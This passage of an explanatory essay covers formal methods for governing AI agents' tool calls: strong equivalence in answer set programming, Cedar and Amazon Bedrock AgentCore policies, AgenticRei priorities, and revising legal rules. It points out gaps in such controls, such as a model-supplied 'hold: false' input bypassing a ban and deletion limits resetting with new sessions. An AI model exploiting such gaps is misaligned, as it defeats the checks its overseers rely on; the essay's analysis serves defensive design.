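| Do anything | can fail | can fail | can fail | It can beat r3 |
| Do anything except beat r3 | survives | can fail | can fail | It can cancel the ban under a hold |
| Only forbid deletion | survives | survives | can fail | The company can't add it |
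| Oppose r3 only if they lose to it | survives | survives | can fail | It has no effect under a hold |
| Not concern deletion, approvals or holds | survives | survives | survives | The company can't add it |

In default logic without priorities, adding normal defaults never destroys an extension. A guard that refuses a deletion whenever at least one extension forbids it would therefore never lose a ban, however many normal defaults the company added. But with the normal versions of r1 to r3, this guard would also ignore the owner's approval, as the section on default logic showed.

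Answer set programming can protect a property with one line:

```
:- hold(X), permitted(X).
```

A rule with nothing before the `:-` is a *constraint*. It rules out every answer set in which its conditions hold, and no later rule can bring such a set back. If somebody adds a rule that permits deleting a held record, the program has no answer set as soon as such a record exists, which affects the other records too. A guard that checks for permission in every answer set must therefore first check that at least one answer set exists.

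### A guarantee over every addition

All the restrictions above rule out some additions, but *strong equivalence* covers every possible addition. *Strongly equivalent logic programs* (Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde, 2001) began research on this property. Two answer set programs P and Q are strongly equivalent if P ∪ R and Q ∪ R have the same answer sets for every program R. A company can then replace P with Q knowing that the replacement will not affect the answer sets, whatever rules it adds later.

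Agreement on today's rules is not enough for this. Suppose a program contains two rules about some archived record:

```
forbidden :- hold.
forbidden :- not hold.
```

An engineer notices that deletion is forbidden either way and replaces both rules with the single fact `forbidden.` The two versions give the same results whatever facts the database supplies. Heuer (2020), in *Automated Verification of Equivalence Properties in Advanced Logic Programs*, uses the same pair in abstract form to show that this is still weaker than strong equivalence. Suppose somebody later adds a rule that puts every undeletable record under a hold:

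```
hold :- forbidden.
```

The engineer's version has one answer set, which contains *forbidden* and *hold*. The original version has none, because every guess fails. If a guess leaves out *hold*, the second rule yields *forbidden* and the new rule then yields *hold*, which contradicts the guess. If a guess includes *hold*, the second rule doesn't apply, and *hold* and *forbidden* can be derived only from each other, so neither is established.

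Nobody can test all possible additions one by one, but a logic with two worlds makes this unnecessary. In the *logic of here-and-there*, which the Dutch logician Arend Heyting described in 1930, an interpretation consists of two sets of atoms. Heuer's intuitive reading is that atoms in the "here" world are provably true and atoms in the "there" world are possibly true. Everything in the first set is also in the second. A pair satisfies formulas as follows:

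- An atom is true if it is in the "here" world.
- "Not A" is true if A is not true in the "there" world.
- "If A, then B" is true if the implication holds in both worlds.

Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde proved that two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when the same pairs satisfy both. For the engineer's change, take a pair whose "here" world is empty and whose "there" world contains *hold* and *forbidden*. This pair satisfies the original rules because the first rule holds in both worlds and the second does not apply when *hold* is in the "there" world. But the pair does not satisfy the fact `forbidden.`, because the "here" world lacks *forbidden*, so the programs are not strongly equivalent.

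Turner's *Strong Equivalence Made Easy* shows how to turn such a pair into an addition that separates the programs. In this case, each atom that is only in the "there" world becomes a condition for the others, which gives the rules `hold :- forbidden.` and `forbidden :- hold.` The proof also shows that if any addition can separate two programs, one containing only facts and single-condition rules can.

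With n atoms there are 3ⁿ pairs, because each atom is in both worlds, only in the "there" world, or in neither. Deciding strong equivalence is in co-NP, while deciding whether two programs of the same kind have the same answer sets is Π₂ᵖ-hard. On the usual assumptions about these classes, it is therefore easier to check that two programs will agree whatever rules are added than to check that they agree as they stand. This is because a pair satisfies a program if it satisfies each rule separately. Adding a rule can only remove pairs, which makes the logic monotonic, whereas an answer set depends on the program as a whole.

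### Checking strong equivalence with anthem

Ordinary theorem provers work with classical logic, so a tool has to translate the two worlds into it. Anthem does this for programs with variables, while earlier tools could compare only programs without them. Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Anthem 2.0*, describe the current version, which makes two copies of each predicate, one for each world. As an example, take a program that consists of the rule `forbidden(X) :- hold(X).` and ask whether adding this constraint changes anything:

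```
:- hold(X), not forbidden(X).
```

With h for "here" and t for "there", the rule becomes two classical formulas:

- For every X, if hold_h(X), then forbidden_h(X).
- For every X, if hold_t(X), then forbidden_t(X).

The constraint becomes two more, since *not forbidden* always refers to the "there" world:

- No X has hold_h(X) without forbidden_t(X).
- No X has hold_t(X) without forbidden_t(X).

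Anthem adds the assumption that whatever is true in the "here" world is also true in the "there" world. It then uses the theorem prover Vampire to try to derive each program's formulas from the other's. The last formula follows directly from the second half of the rule. The one before it also follows, because hold_h(X) implies hold_t(X). The programs with and without the constraint are therefore strongly equivalent for every record.

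Anthem accepts arithmetic but not *aggregates*, which count or add up items, so it couldn't compare two versions of a rule that limits the agent to 100 deletions a day. Heuer originally justified its method with a theorem that mistakenly allowed interpretations in which "2 + 3" and "5" have different values. Fandinno and Lifschitz, in *On Heuer's Procedure for Verifying Strong Equivalence*, pointed out the mistake and proved that the procedure is correct nonetheless.

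*Relating Answer Set Programming and Many-sorted Logics for Formal Verification* (Hansen, 2025) presents anthem as a tool for refactoring, which means rewriting a program without changing what it does. Strong equivalence suits refactoring because it guarantees that the old and new rules are interchangeable inside any larger program. It doesn't show that either version is safe, since even a program that permits all deletions is strongly equivalent to itself. If a later exception breaks a safety property of the old rules, it also breaks that property of the new ones.

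The constraint example is a special case where strong equivalence does establish a safety property. A constraint can only remove answer sets. If adding one leaves the answer sets unchanged whatever other rules are present, then no added rule can produce an answer set that violates it. The company can therefore write a safety property as a constraint and check whether the rules with and without it are strongly equivalent. They are in the example, so under the plain rule `forbidden(X) :- hold(X).`, no later exception can produce a hold without a ban.

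The version of r3 that accompanies r4 fails the test. It ends in `not required(X)`, so adding the fact that deleting a held record is required produces an answer set with a hold and no ban. In general, a constraint built from atoms and `not` passes only if it follows in classical logic from the program's rules, read as plain "if, then" statements. A conclusion that is safe from every addition therefore can't depend on the absence of an exception. Engelfriet's result about added facts, described in the previous section, has the same form.

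Anthem can also prove that a program meets a specification for all permitted inputs. For r1 to r3, such a proof could cover every combination of approvals and holds. The proof applies only to the program as written, so the company would have to redo it after adding a rule.

### What access control learned about changing permissions

Researchers in access control, which concerns who may use which resources in a computer system, faced a similar question in the 1970s. Users can pass permissions to one another, so a safe system may later become unsafe. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models permissions as a table in which each cell lists the rights a user or process has over an object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence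 of commands can add a given right to a cell that lacked it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. They showed that the table can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject in the table, and ownership puts the subjects in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that its subject has over itself.
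3. The commands imitate the machine's moves and create a new subject when the machine needs more tape.
4. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state.

An algorithm for the safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. The safety question is undecidable even though the commands never change and can test only for the presence of rights, not their absence. According to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, the question remains undecidable for monotonic systems, in which nobody can take a right away.

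If no command can create users or objects, the safety question is decidable but *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem that can be solved using memory polynomial in the size of the input. The question is also decidable when each command performs only one operation, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too restricted to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in the original paper, including one in the proof about single-operation commands. They also showed that more natural versions of the safety question are undecidable.

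Harrison and colleagues warned against reading too much into their theorem. It rules out a method that works for all systems, but someone may still prove that a particular system is safe, or find a method for a useful class of systems. The same caution applies to the argument that certificates lapse, because even if some addition can break a property, it may be that no addition the company would accept can do so.

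*Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2005) identifies a useful class of cases in which the question is much easier. It studies policies that several parties write together, in which each statement adds members to a role. A restriction rule lists the roles that nobody may extend with new statements and the roles from which nobody may remove statements. Everything else in the policy can change freely. The analysis considers every policy reachable within those limits.

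In their example, a system administrator lets managers use a resource and lets managers pass access on, but only to employees. The personnel department decides who is a manager or a programmer, and both count as employees. Alice is a manager and has given access to Bob, a programmer. The administrator's rules are fixed, as is the definition of an employee. The personnel department can appoint more managers and programmers but can't dismiss existing managers. Li and colleagues ask four questions about all the policies that could result:

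| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could Eve, an outsider, ever get access? | yes | The company could hire her |
| Will Alice always have access? | yes | She stays a manager, and managers have access |
| Will access always be limited to Alice and Bob? | no | The company could appoint another manager |
| Will everyone with access always be an employee? | yes | Both routes to access require it |

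A program can find who will always have access by removing every statement that anyone is allowed to remove and checking who still has access. It can find who could ever get access by treating every role that may grow as if it contained everyone. It needs to check only these two policies, because adding statements in this language never takes access away. Both calculations take time at most proportional to the cube of the policy's size.

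The question about employees is harder because adding one statement can make the answer false and adding another can make it true again. Its difficulty depends on what the statements can express. If they can only name members and include whole roles, a program can answer in polynomial time. The problem becomes co-NP-complete if statements can also refer to people who have two roles at once, and PSPACE-complete if they can instead refer to chains such as "anyone whom a manager names". If statements can do both, the problem is still decidable, but the smallest counterexample may be exponentially larger than the policy.

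A new rule can remove a permission or a ban, so rules with exceptions lack the property that makes the first two calculations quick. The restrictions on later rules partly restore it. If later rules may only forbid deletion, they can't permit any deletion that today's rule set doesn't, so the company needs to check a "never permitted" claim only once. This resembles restricted monotonicity in the previous section, but with new rules instead of new facts.

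Li and colleagues also propose that a security officer write down the restricted roles and the answers that the company requires. Anyone who wants to change a restricted role would first run the analysis on the proposed policy, and drop the change if any answer differs from the required one. Nobody would have to check changes to the other roles, because the original analysis already allowed for them. Similarly, the company with the database could let its lawyers impose holds freely but require a new proof for every new deletion rule.

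### When the protected property is wrong

Protecting r3 gives the company a certificate that covers every later rule set, but it also blocks exceptions that the company would want. Suppose the judge in the lawsuit receives a sealed copy of a held file, sees that it contains the addresses of people in hiding, and orders the company to erase its own copy. This is a good exception to the hold, which existed only to keep evidence available to that court. But r4 loses to r3, so the guard keeps the file.

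A company can reduce this risk by protecting only a few carefully chosen rules. Hart's remark that few things outweigh the importance of not killing suggests protecting bans whose good exceptions are rare and easy to list. Legal holds are a weaker candidate, since courts can release evidence for many reasons. Protecting the reversible choice also helps. The company can delete a kept record later but may never recover a deleted one, so a protected ban on deletion usually causes only a delay. But when the intruder is copying addresses, a one-night delay is enough to cause the harm.

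The company could also let its chief lawyer lift the protection for a particular record. Since the lawyer's decision would be a new fact, a certificate could still cover all later rules. But it would establish the weaker property that deletion is never permitted under a legal hold unless the chief lawyer has lifted the protection. The value of that property depends on how carefully the lawyer decides, and the certificate provides no evidence about that.

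## Policy languages that govern AI agents

In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, no permission can override a prohibition, so every prohibition has the protection that the company could give r3. AgenticRei, a research prototype from 2026, lets drafters rank a permission above a prohibition. Both can run outside the language model and check an agent's *tool calls*, the requests by which it sends an email or deletes a record.

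### Cedar: any prohibition beats any permission

A Cedar policy starts with `permit` or `forbid`. It can restrict the principal (who is asking), the action and the resource (what the action affects), and add conditions with `when` and `unless`. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, define the decision in three steps:

1. Select the policies that could apply to the request's principal and resource.
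2. Evaluate each of them against the request and the application's data, and keep those that come out true.
3. Allow the request if at least one `permit` and no `forbid` remains. Otherwise deny it.

The order of the policies makes no difference. The deletion rules become:

```
// r2
permit (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource is Record)
when { resource.approved };

// r3
forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource is Record)
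when { resource.hold };

// r4
permit (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource is Record)
when { resource.ordered };
```

The encoding has no policy for r1 because Cedar already denies any deletion that no policy permits. If r1 were written as an unconditional `forbid`, r2 could never override it. The encoding also weakens r4. The court imposed a duty, but Cedar can only allow or deny, so the policy permits the deletion without requiring it.

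If a record is under both a hold and an erasure order, r3 and r4 are both true, and Cedar denies the deletion. No further `permit` can change that. To obey the court, somebody has to edit r3 itself:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource is Record)
when { resource.hold } unless { resource.ordered };
```

McCarthy objected to having to edit old rules in this way, but it is useful here because the company can let many people add permissions while allowing only its lawyers to change r3.

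### What the proofs cover

Cutler and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language whose users can also write machine-checked proofs. They proved that:

- if any `forbid` is true, the decision is to deny;
- if no `permit` is true, the decision is to deny;
- if the decision is to allow, some `permit` was true;
- a policy left out in step 1 could not have been true of the request;
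- a policy that passes Cedar's validator will not cause certain errors when it runs.

The first result holds for every set of policies, so it is a certificate for r3 that covers any policies added later, but not the editing or removal of r3.

Applications run a separate engine written in Rust, and the developers compare it with the Lean model on many random inputs. These tests had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. *How we built Cedar* explains why the developers don't run code generated from the Lean model. Few programmers know Lean, it lacks useful libraries, and it compiles to C, where a compiler bug could create a security hole.

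The first result also requires r3 to evaluate to *true*. According to the Cedar documentation, the engine ignores any policy that causes an error. Suppose the company imports old records that have no `hold` field. For these records r3 causes an error, so the engine ignores it, and r2 allows the deletion if the owner has approved it. The developers debated other ways of handling errors, according to a comment in the Cedar source code. Denying every request after an error would protect the records, but one faulty policy could then stop the whole application.

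Validation is meant to close this gap. The company writes a *schema*, which lists the fields of each kind of object, and the validator checks the policies against it before anyone uses them. If the schema requires a `hold` field, r3 is safe for all records that match the schema, but the company has to make sure that the old records do. If the schema makes the field optional, the validator rejects r3 until it tests whether the field is there. Either of these conditions would pass:

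```
when   { resource has hold && resource.hold }
unless { resource has hold && !resource.hold }
```

The first treats a missing field as "no hold", so the agent can still delete an approved old record. The second forbids the deletion unless the data state that there is no hold. Validation can't determine which of the two the company wants. It is also optional and does not rule out every error. For example, a sum can still exceed Cedar's largest integer.

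### Asking a solver about every request

An *SMT solver* is a program that either finds values that make a formula about numbers, strings and sets true, or proves that none exist. Cedar leaves out loops and other features that would make its policies hard to translate into such formulas. The analysis works as follows:

1. The request and the application's data become unknowns, with types taken from the schema.
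2. Each policy becomes a formula about those unknowns, which also represents the cases where evaluation would fail.
3. Further conditions prevent groups from containing each other in a circle. They cover only the objects that the policies can reach, because a condition on all possible objects could leave the solver unable to answer.
4. The solver looks for a request that violates the property in question. If it finds one, the tool turns the result into a concrete example.

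Let *h* mean that the record is under a hold, *a* that the owner has approved and *o* that a court has ordered erasure. To test whether Cedar ever allows deletion under a hold, the solver searches for values that satisfy h ∧ (a ∨ o) ∧ ¬h. There are none, so Cedar never allows it. After the lawyers edit r3, the formula becomes h ∧ (a ∨ o) ∧ ¬(h ∧ ¬o). This is true when *h* and *o* are both true, so the solver returns the disputed record.

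In 2024, Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that the translation was correct. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof for the full language. If the solver works correctly, the analyses neither miss a violation nor report an impossible one. They assume that every object mentioned in the policies or the data exists in the data. The proofs took 505 hours of work, and the code they verify took 111. As with the main engine, AWS runs a Rust version in production and tests it daily against the verified one.

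Torlak verified five analyses, which check whether a set of policies denies every request, whether it allows every request, whether it allows everything that another set does, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets allow any request in common. The company can check its legal holds by running the last analysis on its own policies and a second set whose only policy permits deleting held records. A demonstration tool found redundant or overshadowed policies in three of eight published example applications, and the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve.

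### Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a platform for running AI agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers could use Cedar policies to control their agents' use of tools. The agents reach the tools through a gateway, which blocks any call that no policy permits. When the gateway lists tools for an agent, it omits those that the policies would always deny.

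AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes two stages of policy checks. When someone writes a policy, or has a language model translate one from English, the service validates it against a schema generated from the tools' descriptions. A solver then looks for policies that allow everything or can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier. When someone attaches policies to a gateway, the service analyses the whole set. In one example, a `permit` lets gold customers receive refunds under $100, but a `forbid` blocks their refunds under $500, so the `permit` never has an effect.

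By default, a finding stops the service from creating the policy, but AWS's *CreatePolicy* describes a setting that ignores all findings. Users can also run a policy in a log-only mode to see its effects before enforcing it.

The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy set, which helps because the effect of editing an exception is easy to misjudge. In AWS's example, a `permit` for bulk discounts has an `unless` clause that excludes limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition that limits the clause to orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exclusion, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The tool reports the new version as more permissive. It would report the same result if the court-order exception were added to r3, and lawyers would have to decide whether that change is acceptable.

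In AgentCore, r3 would also depend on the language model to report holds correctly. According to AWS's *policy schema constraints*, policies there can't define their own object types, such as `Record`, and mostly rely on tags about the user and the inputs to the tool call. A hold is a fact about a record, so r3 would have to get it from the inputs, which the model writes. If the agent wrongly believed a record was free of holds, it could enter `hold: false`, and r3 would not apply.

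Temporal policies, a later addition, offer a way around this. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes them as rules that depend on what the agent has already done in the same session. They use Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar and keeps its rule that any `forbid` wins. The company could write:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"DeleteRecord", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"CheckHold"::response{
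    eventResource: resource,
    input.record: context.input.record,
    output.hold: false
  }
};
```

The agent may now delete a record only if the `CheckHold` tool has looked up the same record within the past hour and found no hold. The service records the tool's answer, so the model can't make it up. A hold imposed after the check would go unnoticed, which is a reason to shorten the one-hour limit. The hold rule is also now a condition of one permission instead of a prohibition, so a later `permit` without that condition would bypass it.

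Each session has its own history, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. The count toward a limit of 100 deletions therefore restarts at zero when the caller opens a new session. Changing the temporal policies ends all open temporal sessions, because their histories no longer match the rules in force.

### AgenticRei: permissions that can beat prohibitions

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, which is designed for organisations where several authorities issue overlapping rules. AgenticRei represents each tool call as an agent, an action and a resource, and passes these to a reasoning engine. Like Cedar, it denies any action that no rule permits, but it also denies the action if an error occurs during evaluation, which Cedar does not.

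In their main example, an organisation forbids its agents to export regulated datasets. A second rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy. A separate `RulePriority` statement ranks the permission above the prohibition. An agent with no credential, or with one from another issuer, can't export the data.

In the deletion example, the lawyers could decide in favour of the court without touching r3, by adding one statement:

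```
:CourtOverHold a metapolicy:RulePriority ;
   metapolicy:greaterPriority :r4 ;
   metapolicy:lesserPriority  :r3 .
```

AgenticRei can also attach an obligation to a permission. For example, an agent that installs software must notify the head of information security. The system registers the obligation with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses the deadline, but it can't make the agent send the notification.

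A *dispensation* waives an obligation. In a banking example, an agent may make a high-value payment only with the treasury's approval, and must then file a report with the US financial crimes authority within 15 days. If the recipient belongs to a legally exempt class, a dispensation removes the duty to report. It does not affect the ban on unapproved payments, which only a higher-priority permission can lift.

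The banking example also shows how easy it is to make mistakes in such rules. The example's description bans only high-value payments without approval, but the only permission in the printed policy requires treasury approval for any amount, so the engine would also refuse small payments without approval. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their system lacks static analysis, which could find an error like this before anyone used the policy.

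In early measurements on one computer, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, mostly for communication between programs. The reasoning took under a millisecond. The prototype only simulates credential checks by comparing the issuer's name with the policy, and does not verify a cryptographic signature.

### What each design gives up

With Cedar, a reader can tell from r3 alone that the engine will deny the deletion of a held record, provided that r3 evaluates without error. With AgenticRei, the reader learns from r3 only that deletion is forbidden unless something outranks it, and a single new `RulePriority` can remove the ban. The ban in the export example also depends on how carefully the compliance authority issues credentials.

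The company could recover Cedar's guarantee by forbidding anyone from ranking a rule above r3. Joshi and colleagues list a procedure of this kind as an open problem. They want a lower authority to be able to extend a higher authority's rules but not override them.

Fixed precedence is easiest to justify when many people can grant permissions. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* describes a photo-sharing service whose users decide who can see their albums. Jane shares an album with her friends and forgets that it contains a photo of a receipt, which she has tagged as private. A system-wide `forbid` on viewing other people's private photos overrides the permission she gave, so her friends can't see the receipt. If users could rank their own permissions above that rule, it would no longer protect them.

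Joshi and colleagues consider an organisation that bans all data exports, a project that needs to export one dataset, and a court that demands another. In Cedar, each exception to a `forbid` has to go into the `forbid` itself, and the resulting text doesn't show which authority outranked which. They also worry about *authority creep*, in which staff gradually relax an agent's limits until it has powers nobody decided to give it. If every relaxation requires a named priority, an auditor can find out when each one happened.

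The claim that engines like Cedar can't express the export policy is too strong. A single `permit` that requires a credential from the compliance authority gives the same decisions, because Cedar denies all other exports by default. However, Cedar has no separate statement of which rule takes priority that a higher authority could control. It also can't express obligations that arise when an action is permitted, which is a more serious omission.

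Joshi and colleagues also argue that a Cedar policy has to list every type of health record a ban covers, whereas AgenticRei applies a ban on a class to all its subclasses. But Cedar policies can refer to groups, and a group can contain other groups, so a ban on a group also covers records that the company adds to it later.

A company could require each action to pass both Cedar's and AgenticRei's checks. Cedar's guarantee about r3 would still hold, because AgenticRei's check could only refuse more requests. The company would put a few protected bans in Cedar and rules that need frequent waivers in AgenticRei. For the disputed record, it would still have to decide which kind of rule r3 is.

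Cedar's proof that any `forbid` overrides any `permit` is about its own authorizer, so a system that only uses Cedar's syntax doesn't inherit the guarantee. For example, NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a permission service whose policies can have Cedar conditions, but where the outcome of a conflict depends on a configured evaluation priority.

### When the default is the wrong way round

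Cedar and AgenticRei are both *default-deny* systems, which refuse any action that no rule permits. A *default-allow* system accepts any action unless a rule forbids it. A policy written for one kind of system can lead to seriously wrong decisions in the other kind.

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, found this problem in his own prototype software, which removes the actions that policies rule out and then chooses an agent's action from the rest. He had first tested it on policies for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers. These policies accept any configuration that no rule rejects. The software matched the published verdicts in all 42 cases that he could encode. When he turned to Cedar's example policies, he realised that his software gave permissions no effect, so it would have allowed every request that no `forbid` matched.

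The deletion policies would fail in the same way:

| Facts about the record | Cedar | The same policies under default-allow |
|---|---|---|
| no approval, hold or order | deny | allow |
| approval or order, no hold | allow | allow |
| hold, whatever else is true | deny | deny |

Only the first row changes, but it covers most customer records. The Cedar encoding has no policy for r1 because the default enforces it, so changing the default removes r1 without changing the policy text. The company could guard against this by adding a `forbid` policy for any deletion that the owner has not approved and a court has not ordered. It would then have to edit that policy whenever it added a new ground for deletion.

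After Chernov corrected the default, his prototype agreed with Cedar on 78 of 81 requests in a video-streaming example. It denied all 71 requests that Cedar denied, though a default-deny system gets most denials right anyway. It allowed only 7 of the 10 that Cedar allowed, and wrongly denied the other three because they depended on time conditions it couldn't represent. It never made the more dangerous error of allowing a request that Cedar denied.

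### Defaults and fixed rules in the laboratories' documents

AI companies also write rules for the model itself in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. In the December 2025 version, the levels from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. No system message, developer or user can override a root-level rule, and most of these rules are prohibitions. The model can set aside a guideline even without an explicit instruction if the context suggests that the user wants something else.

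The company with the database would write r1 as a developer instruction, which a user's request can't override. A later developer message could override it, because a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level. If r3 and r4 arrived in separate developer messages, the newer one would apply, whereas order has no effect in Cedar. If two root-level rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

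Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also separates adjustable defaults from fixed rules. Businesses that build products on Claude can change its default behaviour within limits set by Anthropic, and users can change it further within limits set by the business. A short list of *hard constraints*, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, are meant to hold regardless of any instruction or argument.

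The hard constraints restrict what Claude does but do not require it to prevent others from doing the same things. Claude can therefore always satisfy all of them by refusing to act. Cedar's `forbid` policies have the same property, since a denied request violates none of them. Adding a duty such as r4 to the hard constraints would risk a conflict.

Neither document has a formal semantics, so no solver can derive its consequences. The model has to judge which rules apply, including the rules that nobody may override. Anthropic intends the hard constraints to settle only flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely. Less certain cases are left to Claude's overall judgement. In Cedar, by contrast, r3 applies whenever the `hold` field is true, however weak the case for the hold.

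## Revising the rules after deployment

Suppose the agent asks to delete a record that is under both a legal hold and an erasure order. The guard refuses and alerts the lawyers. The rules give no priority between r3 and r4, so the lawyers have to change the rule set and then work out which earlier proofs are still valid. If the agent had misread its task instead, they would not change the rules.

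### Changes that would settle the erasure order

The table lists the lawyers' options in defeasible deontic logic. The guard allows a deletion only if it can prove that the deletion is permitted or required.

| Change | Record under a hold and an order | What the company must recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Add the priority r4 > r3 | Duty to delete | Claims about records under both |
| Add a narrower rule that beats r3 | Duty to delete if the court has its own copy | Claims about records under both, where the court has a copy |
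| Rewrite r4 as a defeater | No duty either way, so the guard refuses | Claims about any record under an order |
| Withdraw r4 from now on | Duty to keep | Claims that ordered deletions go ahead |
| Withdraw r4 retroactively | Duty to keep, in the past as well | The same claims, and verdicts on past deletions |

The priority r4 > r3 invalidates the certificate about legal holds, but it has an effect only where both rules apply. So the company doesn't have to recheck the claim that the agent may delete any approved record not under a hold.

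The narrower rule suits the judge who already has a sealed copy of the file:

```
r5: record, hold, ordered, court_copy ⇒O delete
r5 > r3
```

Rule r4 beats r1 and r5 beats r3, so by team defeat the agent has a duty to delete. The guard still blocks deletion of any other held record. In *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo (2008) call such an added exception a *derogation* and give the example of a region that departs from a national norm.

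The company has to obey a court order, so a defeater, *record, ordered* ⤳ *delete*, is the wrong rule for one. It would lift the ban on deleting without creating a duty to delete. A defeater would fit the intruder case better, although this guard would still not delete the addresses unless a permission is provable.

### Withdrawing a rule

Suppose the company adopts r4 > r3 in March and the agent deletes several held records in April. In June an appeal court decides that erasure orders of this kind were unlawful, and the company withdraws r4.

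Governatori and Rotolo distinguish two kinds of withdrawal. *Abrogation* ends a rule from that point on and usually leaves its earlier effects in place. *Annulment* also cancels the earlier effects, as if the rule had never applied. If the company abrogates r4, the April deletions remain lawful. If it annuls r4, then r1 and r3 forbade those deletions all along, so the deletions count as violations even though the agent followed the rules it had at the time. If r1 also carries a duty to restore deleted records, the annulment creates that duty, perhaps for records that have no backup. In both cases r1 to r3 govern future deletions, so the original certificate again describes the rules in force.

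Some withdrawals fall between the two. Suppose a 2006 law classes people with an income below €5,000 as needy, and needy people may live in council housing for free. In 2007 legislators lower the limit to €3,000 and give needy people medical aid. According to Governatori and Rotolo, lawyers may argue that someone who earns €4,000 keeps the free housing but doesn't qualify for the medical aid. On that reading, the old classification still applies to housing but not to medical aid.

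Repealing a rule is hard to express by editing conclusions. Governatori and Rotolo describe a rule that people with a high income pay the top tax rate, and a taxpayer who has a high income. If an editor strikes "high income" from the conclusions and rebuilds the rules from what remains, the new rule makes everyone pay the top rate. Deleting the rule itself works for annulment, but it also removes earlier effects that an abrogation should preserve.

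Withdrawing a conclusion can also add new ones. One of the AGM postulates, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed as conditions for rational belief change, requires that giving up a belief adds no new ones. Defeasible rules can't satisfy this requirement. If the company withdraws its conclusion that an approved record is under a hold, it gains permission to delete the record. It should therefore check for new permissions as well as lost duties after any withdrawal.

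In the second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo label each rule with the time it is in force and the version of the legal system that contains it. A query has to specify both. Under the April version, the agent had to delete the records in April, but under the June version, in which r4 is annulled with effect from March, it had to keep them that month. To answer both queries, the company has to store every version of its rules.

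Annulment also has to account for conclusions that depended indirectly on the rule. Suppose a duty to delete leads to a notice to the customer, and the notice leads to an entry in the annual report. If the company annuls r4, the duty and the notice lapse, and so does the entry unless another rule supports it. The logic marks each dependent conclusion as null and checks for independent support. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, later concluded that simpler methods, without the two timelines, can capture significant aspects of these changes under some restrictions.

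### Changing only the priorities

Lawyers in court can rarely change the facts or the statutes, but they can argue about which rule prevails. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an immigrant whom the Italian army rejects under an article of the constitution. The army argues that the constitution prevails because it is the higher law, while his lawyer argues that a 1992 statute prevails because it covers his case specifically.

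The paper proves that deciding whether any change of priorities could alter a given conclusion is NP-complete. *Revision of defeasible preferences* (Olivieri, Cristani and Scannapieco, 2019) again gives this hardness as its main result. NP-completeness describes the worst case, but for the disputed record, r4's conditions all hold and only r3 blocks it at the last step, so adding r4 > r3 is enough to change the conclusion.

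No change of priorities can alter some conclusions, and two tests from the 2012 paper identify many of them:

- If no chain of rules leads from the facts to a conclusion, even when one ignores all opposition, no priority can establish it.
- If a chain does lead to a conclusion, and no rule against any of its steps could ever apply, no priority can remove it.

If a record has neither approval nor an order, no rule opposes the ban on deleting it. The company therefore never has to recheck such records when it changes the ranking of r1 to r4.

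Governatori and colleagues also compare two ways of reversing a conclusion that several rules support. An editor can give one opposing rule priority over all of them, or give a different opposing rule priority over each. In their example, the first method takes fewer edits. But if a later exception defeats the one opposing rule, the editor has to start again, whereas the second method requires adding only one more priority. A company that expects more exceptions therefore has a reason to prefer the second method.

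### Finding conflicts automatically

A program that searches for rules with opposite verdicts on the same act will find the conflict between r3 and r4. It will miss a conflict between r3 and a new duty to purge expired accounts unless it is also given the fact that purging an account deletes the customer's record.

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) uses inheritance to find conflicts between norms. Bans pass down to more specific acts, so a ban on deleting records also forbids purging accounts. Duties pass up to more general acts, so a duty to purge an account is also a duty to delete a record. Two norms conflict if they give contradictory verdicts in a situation where both apply.

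When two norms really conflict, the later one takes precedence. A specific permission creates an exception to an earlier general ban, but is cancelled if the ban comes later. Olson and colleagues describe the familiar principle that the more specific norm takes precedence as a red herring. They argue that where it seems to hold regardless of order, the norms don't contradict each other. For example, someone can obey both "you must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning" by cooking something other than vegetables.

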